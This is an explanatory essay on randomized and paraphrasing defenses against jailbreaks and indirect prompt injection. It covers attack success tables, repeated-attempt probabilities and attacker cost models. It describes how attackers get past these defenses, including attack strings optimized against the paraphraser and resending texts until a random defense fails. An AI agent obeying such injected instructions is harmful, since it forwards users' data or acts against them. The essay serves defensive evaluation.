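A defense can change how the text is split into tokens without changing any characters. Many models build tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging common pairs. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) skipped a random share of these merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model then receives a different, longer sequence of tokens for the same text.

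The best setting skipped 40% of the merges. The table shows how often three small models answered harmful requests, with and without a GCG string.

| Model | With string, normal tokens | With string, random splitting | No string, normal tokens | No string, random splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

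Splitting helped on two models, but about half of the attacks on them still worked. On Vicuna, it also made plain harmful requests succeed more often. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse requests written in normal tokens and refuse less reliably when the tokens are unusual. Training a model to treat an email as data could have the same weakness, though this experiment didn't test that.

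The Gemini tests showed that the markers Hines and colleagues insert into untrusted text have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues estimate that their version roughly doubles the tokens in the untrusted part of the prompt, typically adding 100 to 200.

### What a paraphrase removes

Jain and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. They compared the results with the success rate of the same harmful requests without an attack string.

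| Model | With string | With string, then paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

The paraphrase removed nearly all of the string's effect but kept the request. That was enough to protect Vicuna, which usually refuses such requests. Alpaca answers most of them even without the string, so paraphrasing hardly helped. The small improvement on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

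Paraphrasing also reduced optimized attacks to about the strength of plain instructions when the attacks were injected through a tool's output. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested 100 cases in which text returned by a tool told an agent to do something harmful. With no defense, plain instructions succeeded 56% of the time on an agent built on Vicuna and 9% on one built on Llama 3. Instructions with an added attack string, optimized without paraphrasing in mind, succeeded 53% and 8% of the time after being paraphrased.

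Models have often learned to refuse the request in a jailbreak when it appears without the adversarial string. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself, such as a request to forward a message, so a model is less likely to refuse it after the string is removed.

### Why ordinary instructions survive

A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text and changes its wording. If an attack works through its meaning, the paraphrase passes it on. For example, Dana needs to know about the supplier's request to confirm with the warehouse by noon, so a good paraphrase has to include it. The assistant can then mistake the new sentence for an instruction as easily as the old one. A paraphraser that dropped every request would make the summary useless, and one that dropped only malicious requests would first have to solve the problem of detecting injections.

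Some attacks in ordinary language do depend on their wording, so how much paraphrasing protects against them varies. Shi and colleagues tested paraphrasing on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario described earlier, using another model to rewrite the retrieved text. The figures are the success rates of the best attack text that each search method found.

| Search method | No defense | Paraphrasing, attack not built for it | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
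|---|---|---|---|
| Actor–Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Beam Search adds random-looking tokens to its texts, and its success rate fell the most, as expected from Jain and colleagues' results. Actor–Critic and TAP write in ordinary language, but Actor–Critic's success rate still fell by almost half, so its best text must have relied partly on particular phrases.

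The adaptive versions of Actor–Critic and Beam Search did worse than the static ones, as they did against some of the other defenses. But an attacker can choose the method, and adaptive TAP succeeded 95.2% of the time. It found its best text after about 1,080 queries, compared with 4,320 against the undefended model. Each figure comes from a single search, so the difference may be chance, but these results give no evidence that paraphrasing made the attacker work harder.

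Paraphrasing looked much more effective on older models. Shi and colleagues tested it on an email assistant, using attacks that weren't adapted to paraphrasing. Actor–Critic and Beam Search succeeded at most 1% of the time on both versions of Gemini 1.5, but TAP succeeded 40% of the time on the smaller version and 36.4% on the larger.

### Attacks on the paraphraser

The paraphraser is another language model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too. Jain and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone with full access to a paraphraser could get it to reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who couldn't see inside the paraphraser, and left that case to future research.

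Zhan and colleagues applied the idea to agents. Attack strings optimized against both the paraphraser and the agent succeeded 79% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 54% on the Llama 3 agent. The Llama 3 rate is six times that of the plain instruction with no defense. An attacker who can get past the paraphraser therefore regains the benefit of exact wording, the only advantage paraphrasing had removed.

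These attackers knew both models' internals and every prompt, and they optimized a separate string for each case. A stranger writing to Dana would rarely have that much access if her assistant used commercial models. TAP's result on Gemini is more worrying for such assistants because TAP needs only the model's output.

### The better the model copes, the weaker the defense

Image researchers had already tried random changes to the input, such as resizing a picture or adding noise before classifying it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* why these defenses shouldn't be expected to make models more robust. Their paper, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most of these defenses had too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks.

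A defense with more randomness has a second problem. Write f for the model, x for an input and t for a random change. The defender wants f(t(x)) = f(x) for ordinary inputs, since otherwise the change harms honest users. Developers usually get closer to this by training the model on randomly changed inputs so that it learns to ignore the changes. But a model that ignores the changes on ordinary inputs tends to ignore them on attacks as well. In the extreme case, f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input, and the defended system behaves like the undefended one. Gao and colleagues showed that the protection shrinks as the model becomes less sensitive to the random changes.

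For Dana's assistant, the equivalent of that training is the model's general ability to read messy text. A weak model might fail to understand an injected instruction with 5% of its letters replaced, but it would also struggle to read the delivery date. A strong model can probably read both. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues found that a weak attack text succeeded in 4% of new conversations, while a version with missing vowels and odd capital letters succeeded in 32%. A defense that alters text at random may therefore sometimes strengthen an attack.

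Paraphrasing moves the same trade-off to another model, the paraphraser. The target model receives clean sentences, so it doesn't have to handle garbled text. But a paraphraser that preserves the sender's meaning more faithfully also preserves an injected instruction more faithfully.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines the two approaches by voting over several rewrites that keep the meaning. A trained component chooses the type of rewrite. Across three models and three jailbreak attacks, its defense had the best balance of protection and normal performance among those compared. This is better for the user than random character changes, but by Gao and colleagues' reasoning, it should help least against attacks that any accurate rewrite would preserve.

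### How much of the benefit is due to randomness

Jain and colleagues generated their paraphrases with some randomness, and Robey and colleagues chose new random characters for every copy, but neither group compared its results with those of a fixed version of the same change. GCG's strings might fail just as often if the application always paraphrased in the same way. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that defenses are often just as strong without randomness, and that randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. It recommends testing a fixed counterpart of every random defense.

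A huge number of possible rewrites doesn't guarantee protection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an adversarial input that works for a moderate number of random draws often works for the rest.

### What altered text costs the user

The loss of quality depends on which part of the prompt the application rewrites. Jain and colleagues paraphrased the user's own instructions, and performance on a general benchmark fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Jain and colleagues also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, which is too short for many emails.

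Shi and colleagues paraphrased only the retrieved email, which suits Dana's assistant better. They saw no loss in quality, as the summaries scored an average of 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. But the test used spam emails, and a summary leaves out most details. The researchers expect a significant loss on complicated or detailed prompts, and a larger one with a cheaper paraphraser.

Replacing characters at random lowered scores more. With ten copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 62.1% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question. On OpenBookQA, which has four choices, it fell from 33.8% to 23.2%. Guessing would get 25%, so the model lost the small ability it had shown on OpenBookQA, though Robey and colleagues describe the two scores as close.

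They also describe a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and they report that it restored normal performance on one benchmark and still blocked attacks. The rule as described can't do both, because when an attack fails on the altered copies, the vote finds no jailbreak and the application returns the model's answer to the intact attack. The published description probably contains a mistake.

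None of these tests separately measures damage to code, names or numbers, where a small change matters most. If an application has a 5% chance of replacing each character, a ten-digit phone number stays intact about 60% of the time and a 40-character web address about 13% of the time. The vote doesn't repair this damage, because the application returns an answer based on one altered copy. The damage is usually visible, though, because most of the 100 possible replacements for a digit aren't digits.

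Errors in a paraphrase are harder to notice because the result reads well. If the paraphraser turns "by noon" into "soon", or changes the delivery day to Thursday, Dana has no reason to doubt the summary. Paraphrasing is especially unsuitable for code, because changing a single name can break a program. Random token splitting carries less of this risk because it leaves the characters unchanged, but it still lowered Vicuna's score on the general benchmark from 54.4% to 47.6%.

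A paraphraser may also refuse to rewrite the text. Shi and colleagues point out that a refusal can act as an extra filter, because the target model never sees the attack. But a paraphraser that is stricter than the target can also block text the target would have accepted. For example, a newsletter warning Dana about online fraud might be left out of her summary.

Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start. The application can't run the two at the same time, as it can with many filters. Adding random delimiters takes a fraction of a millisecond, while paraphrasing takes a full model call for every email. Voting needs N calls, and each one adds to the computing bill, but they can run at the same time. For Vicuna, going from two copies to ten raised the time per prompt only from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds.

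Jain and colleagues consider paraphrasing most realistic as a second step, for text that a detector has already flagged. If the detector flags a harmless email, Dana gets a slightly worse summary instead of losing the email, and her other messages keep their exact wording. However, any attack the detector misses reaches the assistant unaltered.

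## Repeated attempts and the attacker's cost

In Wang and colleagues' example with 100 delimiter pairs, an attack succeeds 5.95% of the time. An attacker who sends Dana one malicious email will probably fail, but will probably succeed at least once by sending 50. The protection she gets from a randomized prompt therefore depends on how much each attempt costs the attacker.

### What an attacker pays

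An attacker first prepares a text, which takes queries to a model, money and time, and then uses it. Let F be the cost of preparation, c the cost of each attempt and p the per-attempt success probability. Suppose that the defender detects a failed attempt with probability d, and that detection costs the attacker L, perhaps the price of a new account. On average, each success takes 1/p attempts, including (1 − p)/p failures. For an attacker who gets n successes from one text,

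cost per success = F/n + (c + (1 − p)·d·L)/p.

A randomized prompt that lowers p raises the second part. It may also raise F, if the randomness makes good texts harder to find. But if attempts are almost free and nobody notices the failures, c and d·L are close to zero, and dividing them by 5% still gives a small number.

The cost of preparation matters less as the number of targets grows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the text cost $10 to prepare and worked 5% of the time, it would work on about 50 targets, at a preparation cost of 20 cents each.

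### The chance of at least one success

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Per-attempt success probability | Average attempts per success | Chance of success within 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.95% (100 pairs) | 17 | 95% | 49 |
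| 5% (an endless list) | 20 | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% | 2,995 |

If the developer replaces the list of 100 delimiter pairs with an endless one, the attacker needs three more attempts per success. To make it unlikely that any of 50 attempts succeeds, the developer has to reduce the success rate of attacks that don't guess the delimiter.

### When attempts aren't independent

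An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. Shi and colleagues strengthened the weak text with only 100 rounds of random changes, which left it with missing vowels and odd capitals and cut the average number of attempts per success from 25 to about three.

The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success when an attack fails for a lasting reason. Suppose a text works 10% of the time on half of all assistants and never on the other half. The average is 5%, for which the formula gives a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts on an assistant succeeds. The actual chance is about 50%, because repetition doesn't help against the half that resist. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so if p differs between targets, the average chance of success is lower than the formula gives for the average p. When an assistant reads several malicious emails in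 one request, the same delimiter also applies to all of them, so they aren't fully independent attempts.

In published results, repeated attempts raised the attacker's success rate, but by less than they would have if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly have succeeded by the 200th, but VentureBeat reported 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 computer-use scenarios in a later test. If it used the same number here, the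 attacker never succeeded in three of them, even without the added safeguards.

The September 2026 system card gives enough detail to check directly whether the attempts were independent. In its coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with and without probes that look for injected instructions in what the model reads. The last column, calculated from the success rates, is the number of scenarios that would have had at least one success if every attempt had been equally likely to work. All three models used extended thinking.

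| Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.3% | 7 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

Successes were clustered in every row, partly because a separate safety filter sent many requests for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, so those rows mix models of different strength. But successes against Sonnet 5 were also clustered, even though the filter rerouted none of its requests. In the computer-use tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, the chance of all five falling in the same one would have been about 1 in 38,000.

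When a stronger version of the attacker targeted Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. The average number of attempts per success rose from 1.1 to 5.5, which matters only if the attacker can't make four or five more attempts. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios.

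Attacks succeed less often when nobody has tailored them to the model. Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection reuses attacks from public contests like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. The benchmark's 2026 edition has 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
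| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most others reached between 24% and 53%. The gap between these results and those from the coding tests is a reason to report both the number of attempts and how the attacker prepared.

Clustering protects one person from an attacker who keeps trying, but it doesn't reduce the number of victims of a mass mailing. If a text succeeds 5% of the time on average, sending it to a thousand inboxes produces about 50 victims, however the successes are distributed.

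### How fresh randomness can help the attacker

A defense that makes a new random draw for each request can give an attacker more reason to resend the same text. Keane Lucas and colleagues made this argument about image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They called the effect the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Their attacker resubmits one input and doesn't need to learn anything from the failures.

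Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn defense handles a given input correctly. If the developer draws once and keeps that defense, every attempt with the input has the same result, so the defense survives N attempts with probability q. If the developer makes a new draw for each attempt, the defense survives only if all N draws are good, which has probability qᴺ. This is lower than q whenever N is more than 1 and q is strictly between 0 and 1.

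For example, suppose an email always works against 5% of the delimiters on a list and never against the rest. If Dana's assistant picks one delimiter at random and keeps it, the email has a 5% chance of ever working, no matter how often the attacker sends it. If the assistant picks a new delimiter at random for each request, the chance that at least one of 50 copies works is 92%.

The fixed delimiter is better only on average. If it is one of the vulnerable 5%, the email works every time, for every customer who shares the delimiter. New draws spread the same average risk more evenly, so the email works in about 5% of inboxes instead of all or none. A provider that fears one enormous breach more than many small ones may reasonably prefer new draws.

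Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a fixed version that used the same noise patterns every time. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used the results to calculate how often repeated submissions would produce at least one error. As the number of submissions grew, the random version's accuracy fell while the fixed version's stayed level, even with 100 copies per vote, the number the defense's designers had used. The experiment used ordinary pictures, so it measured the effect of repetition separately from that of a well-designed attack.

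They also tested three defenses against optimized attacks, comparing a random version of each with a fixed one. The two versions of smoothing were equally robust once each vote used about five copies. For a defense that adds noise and then moves the picture toward what is typical under its model, the two versions were nearly identical.

The third defense, DiffPure, did better with randomness. It adds noise to a picture to try to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

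| Noise used by DiffPure | Pictures classified correctly under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| New random noise each time | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues emphasize that fixed noise keeps about three quarters of the robustness of random noise. Still, the attack succeeded on 33% of pictures with fixed noise and 12% with random noise, a large difference. Using three patterns in turn worked as well as random noise. An attacker can predict a simple rotation, so the gain seems to come from varying the noise rather than keeping it secret. The changing noise may interfere with the attack's step-by-step search, in which case a better search might remove some of the benefit.

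The 88% figure also assumes that the attacker submits each picture only once. If every picture had the same 12% chance of being misclassified on each attempt, four attempts would fool the random version 40% of the time, which is worse than the fixed version's 33%. The true figure is probably lower, because some pictures are likely to be classified correctly on every random draw.

Unlike these classifiers, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same email can fail today and work tomorrow even if the prompt never changes. Drawing a new option for each attempt adds to this effect only if some options are weaker than others. If a text works 10% of the time with half of the templates and never with the rest, it has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts when the defender picks one template at random and keeps it. The chance rises to 92% when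 the defender picks a new template for each attempt. If the options are interchangeable delimiters and the text works 5% of the time with each, the chance is 92% either way.

### The risk of keeping a secret fixed

The Nag Factor assumes an attacker who sends the same text every time, but in practice anyone who can send a text twice can also change it. As with memory addresses, an attacker who changes the guess each time finds a fixed value in about half as many attempts.

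Leaks are more dangerous when a secret is fixed, because a direct attacker may need only one request to learn it. The attacker's gain from a leak depends on the attack. One leak would have made a fixed string useless in the tests of random field names on web pages, but would have done the defender little harm in Whetlan's summarization test.

Developers have good reason to re-randomize a string that an attack has to match, such as a delimiter. They have much less reason to re-randomize the wording of the instructions, because some wordings are weaker than others and a persistent attacker can keep trying until a weak one comes up. A developer can use the best available template every time and change only its delimiter.

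### What it costs to prepare an attack

In tests on the undefended Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues counted the queries each search method made before finding its best attack text. Across 12 combinations of private data, format and tool, TAP needed between 1,080 and 4,860 queries, Actor–Critic up to 23,760 and Beam Search up to 250,375. Actor–Critic and Beam Search usually needed more queries than TAP, but a highly successful text still cost less than $10.

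Each count runs up to the best text the search found, not to a fixed success rate, so a low count does not necessarily mean a weak defense. Against the checking model that sees only the user's request and the proposed action, TAP's count was 540, but its best text worked only 3% of the time and the search found nothing better afterwards.

The query counts are comparable when the success rates are about equal. In the calendar test, TAP's best text against the undefended model worked every time and took 4,320 queries to find. When the prompt included examples of injections, the best text worked 98.4% of the time and took 1,620 queries. A single search for each setting can't show that the defense made the attacker's work easier, but there is no sign that the defense made that work harder.

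Two searches of equal length are also comparable. In the email test, Beam Search made 12,519 queries against Gemini 2.0 and the same number against Gemini 2.5. Its best text worked 74.8% of the time on the older model and 4.2% on the newer one, which Google had trained on examples of attacks. The drop reflects a real increase in the effort an attack takes, although TAP still found a text that worked 53.6% of the time on the newer model, with 2,160 queries.

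None of these tests compares a prompt that changes on every request with a fixed one. To measure how randomness affects an attacker's preparation, an evaluator would need to run many searches for attacks against each version and count the queries needed to reach the same success rate.

Automation also saves the attacker's time, so a defense that requires trying more variations deters attackers less. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

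### How much cost would make an attacker give up?

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate how much defense makes an attack unprofitable. The defender moves first and chooses two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how fast the defender finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it. The repair rate, μ, is how fast the defender ends an attack that has succeeded. The attacker sees both rates and chooses how much effort, a, to put into looking for the weakness.

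If r is the attacker's search productivity, the attacker finds the weakness at rate r·a. Both sides' search times are random, and the chance that the attacker gets there first is

r·a ÷ (r·a + m).

A successful attack lasts 1/μ on average and is worth v to the attacker per unit of time. Effort costs c per unit, which the attacker pays in advance. The expected payoff is therefore

(v/μ) × r·a ÷ (r·a + m) − c·a.

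Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no amount will. That first bit adds v·r/(m·μ) per unit and costs c. The attacker therefore gives up when

m·μ ≥ v·r/c.

In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, v is 4 and the other values are all 1. The threshold is 4 but m·μ is 1, so attacking is worthwhile. The attacker's optimal effort is 1, which gives an even chance of finding the weakness first. The defender could reach the threshold by doubling both rates. The next table instead keeps the defender's rates fixed and raises the cost of effort.

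| Cost of effort (c) | Threshold (v·r/c) | Attacker's best effort | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The values are illustrative and don't come from data on real attacks. The model also contains no random prompts. It shows what a higher cost would achieve, but not whether changing delimiters or templates would raise that cost.

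Randomness could lower r by making the attacker's search less productive. Halving r lowers the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 29%, just as doubling c does. But randomness can also slow the defender's testing. A tester can confirm a repair to a fully predictable system by repeating the attack once, but Majumdar and Chavan note that one passed retest isn't enough for a randomized system. It takes 299 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time. If randomness halved both r and m, the attacker would be exactly as likely to succeed as before.

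The model fits some attacks on Dana better than others. If an injected instruction gives the attacker lasting access to her inbox, a fast repair limits the attacker's gain. But if the instruction forwards her invoices once, a later repair can't undo the theft, so only discovery before the attack helps. For a one-time theft worth V, the same reasoning gives the condition m ≥ V·r/c.

Even when a defender could deter every attack, doing so may not be worth the money. In one of the paper's examples, a unit of discovery costs 1.5, a unit of repair costs 2, and a successful attack costs the defender 8 per unit of time. With these costs, the defender's best choice leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of success.

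### Limits on direct attackers

Chatbot users have accounts, so a provider can count a user's requests and close the account after suspicious ones. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, but only a 40% chance if the provider allows ten.

This kind of limit works only against attackers who need many attempts. AI4I (2026), a research institute, ran automated jailbreaks against frontier models and found that the successful ones usually came within the first one or two revisions. A limit of ten requests would have stopped few of them. It would work much better against the fixed, prewritten attacks in the same study, which succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Both results are for jailbreaks, so the numbers may differ for injected instructions.

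Detection can end a series of attempts sooner than a fixed limit. Suppose the provider detects each failure with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. Let S be the chance of succeeding before that happens. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and starts again, so

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 5.95% and d at 10%, S is 39%. An infinitely long list of delimiters would lower S to 34%. Doubling the detection rate to 20% instead would lower S to 24%, so better monitoring can help more than a longer list.

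This assumes that a banned attacker can't return. With p at 5% and d at 10%, an attacker loses about two accounts for every success. That loss is a serious setback if each account requires a verified identity and a trivial one if it requires only an email address. An attacker can also do most of the preparation on another copy of the model, where the provider of Dana's assistant sees none of the failures. Since the Gemini tests had no rate limits or monitoring, their query counts don't show how many attempts a real provider would tolerate.

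### Limits on indirect attackers

Someone who attacks Dana by email risks less and may not need many attempts. TechRepublic reported average success rates for indirect attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models that equal one success in about 27 to 34 attempts, though these rates aren't estimates of real breaches.

The provider can't limit how many strangers write to Dana, but a malicious email becomes an attempt only when the assistant reads it, so the way she uses the assistant limits the number of attempts. This slows down an attacker who is targeting Dana specifically. It hardly affects one who sends a single email to each of a thousand people, because no inbox receives enough attempts to look unusual.

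Failed attacks are also harder to punish. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, and that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target. Both points are reasonable, but a detected sender may lose only a throwaway address, in which case L in the cost formula is close to zero. A provider also can't safely treat one alarm as proof of an attack. Shi and colleagues set one of their filters to flag 1% of harmless text, a rate they consider high. At that rate, a provider handling a million harmless emails a day would get 10,000 false alarms.

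Detection is more useful against indirect attacks as a way to protect other inboxes. A provider that recognizes a malicious text in one customer's mail can block copies of it elsewhere, which raises the repair rate in Majumdar and Chavan's model even if nobody finds the sender. This works best against mass mailings, where the attacker saves money by reusing one text. Rewording the email for each recipient makes it harder to block, but the attacker then has to pay for the variations and risk that some don't work.

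Detectors can also stop the attempt itself. In Anthropic's browser tests, which used attacks developed against an older model, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. None succeeded when the product checked both what the model read and what it tried to do. If attempts were independent, zero successes in 1,100 would put the success rate below about 0.27% with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that limit, an attacker would still have a 42% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. An attacker who adapted to the safeguards might do better.
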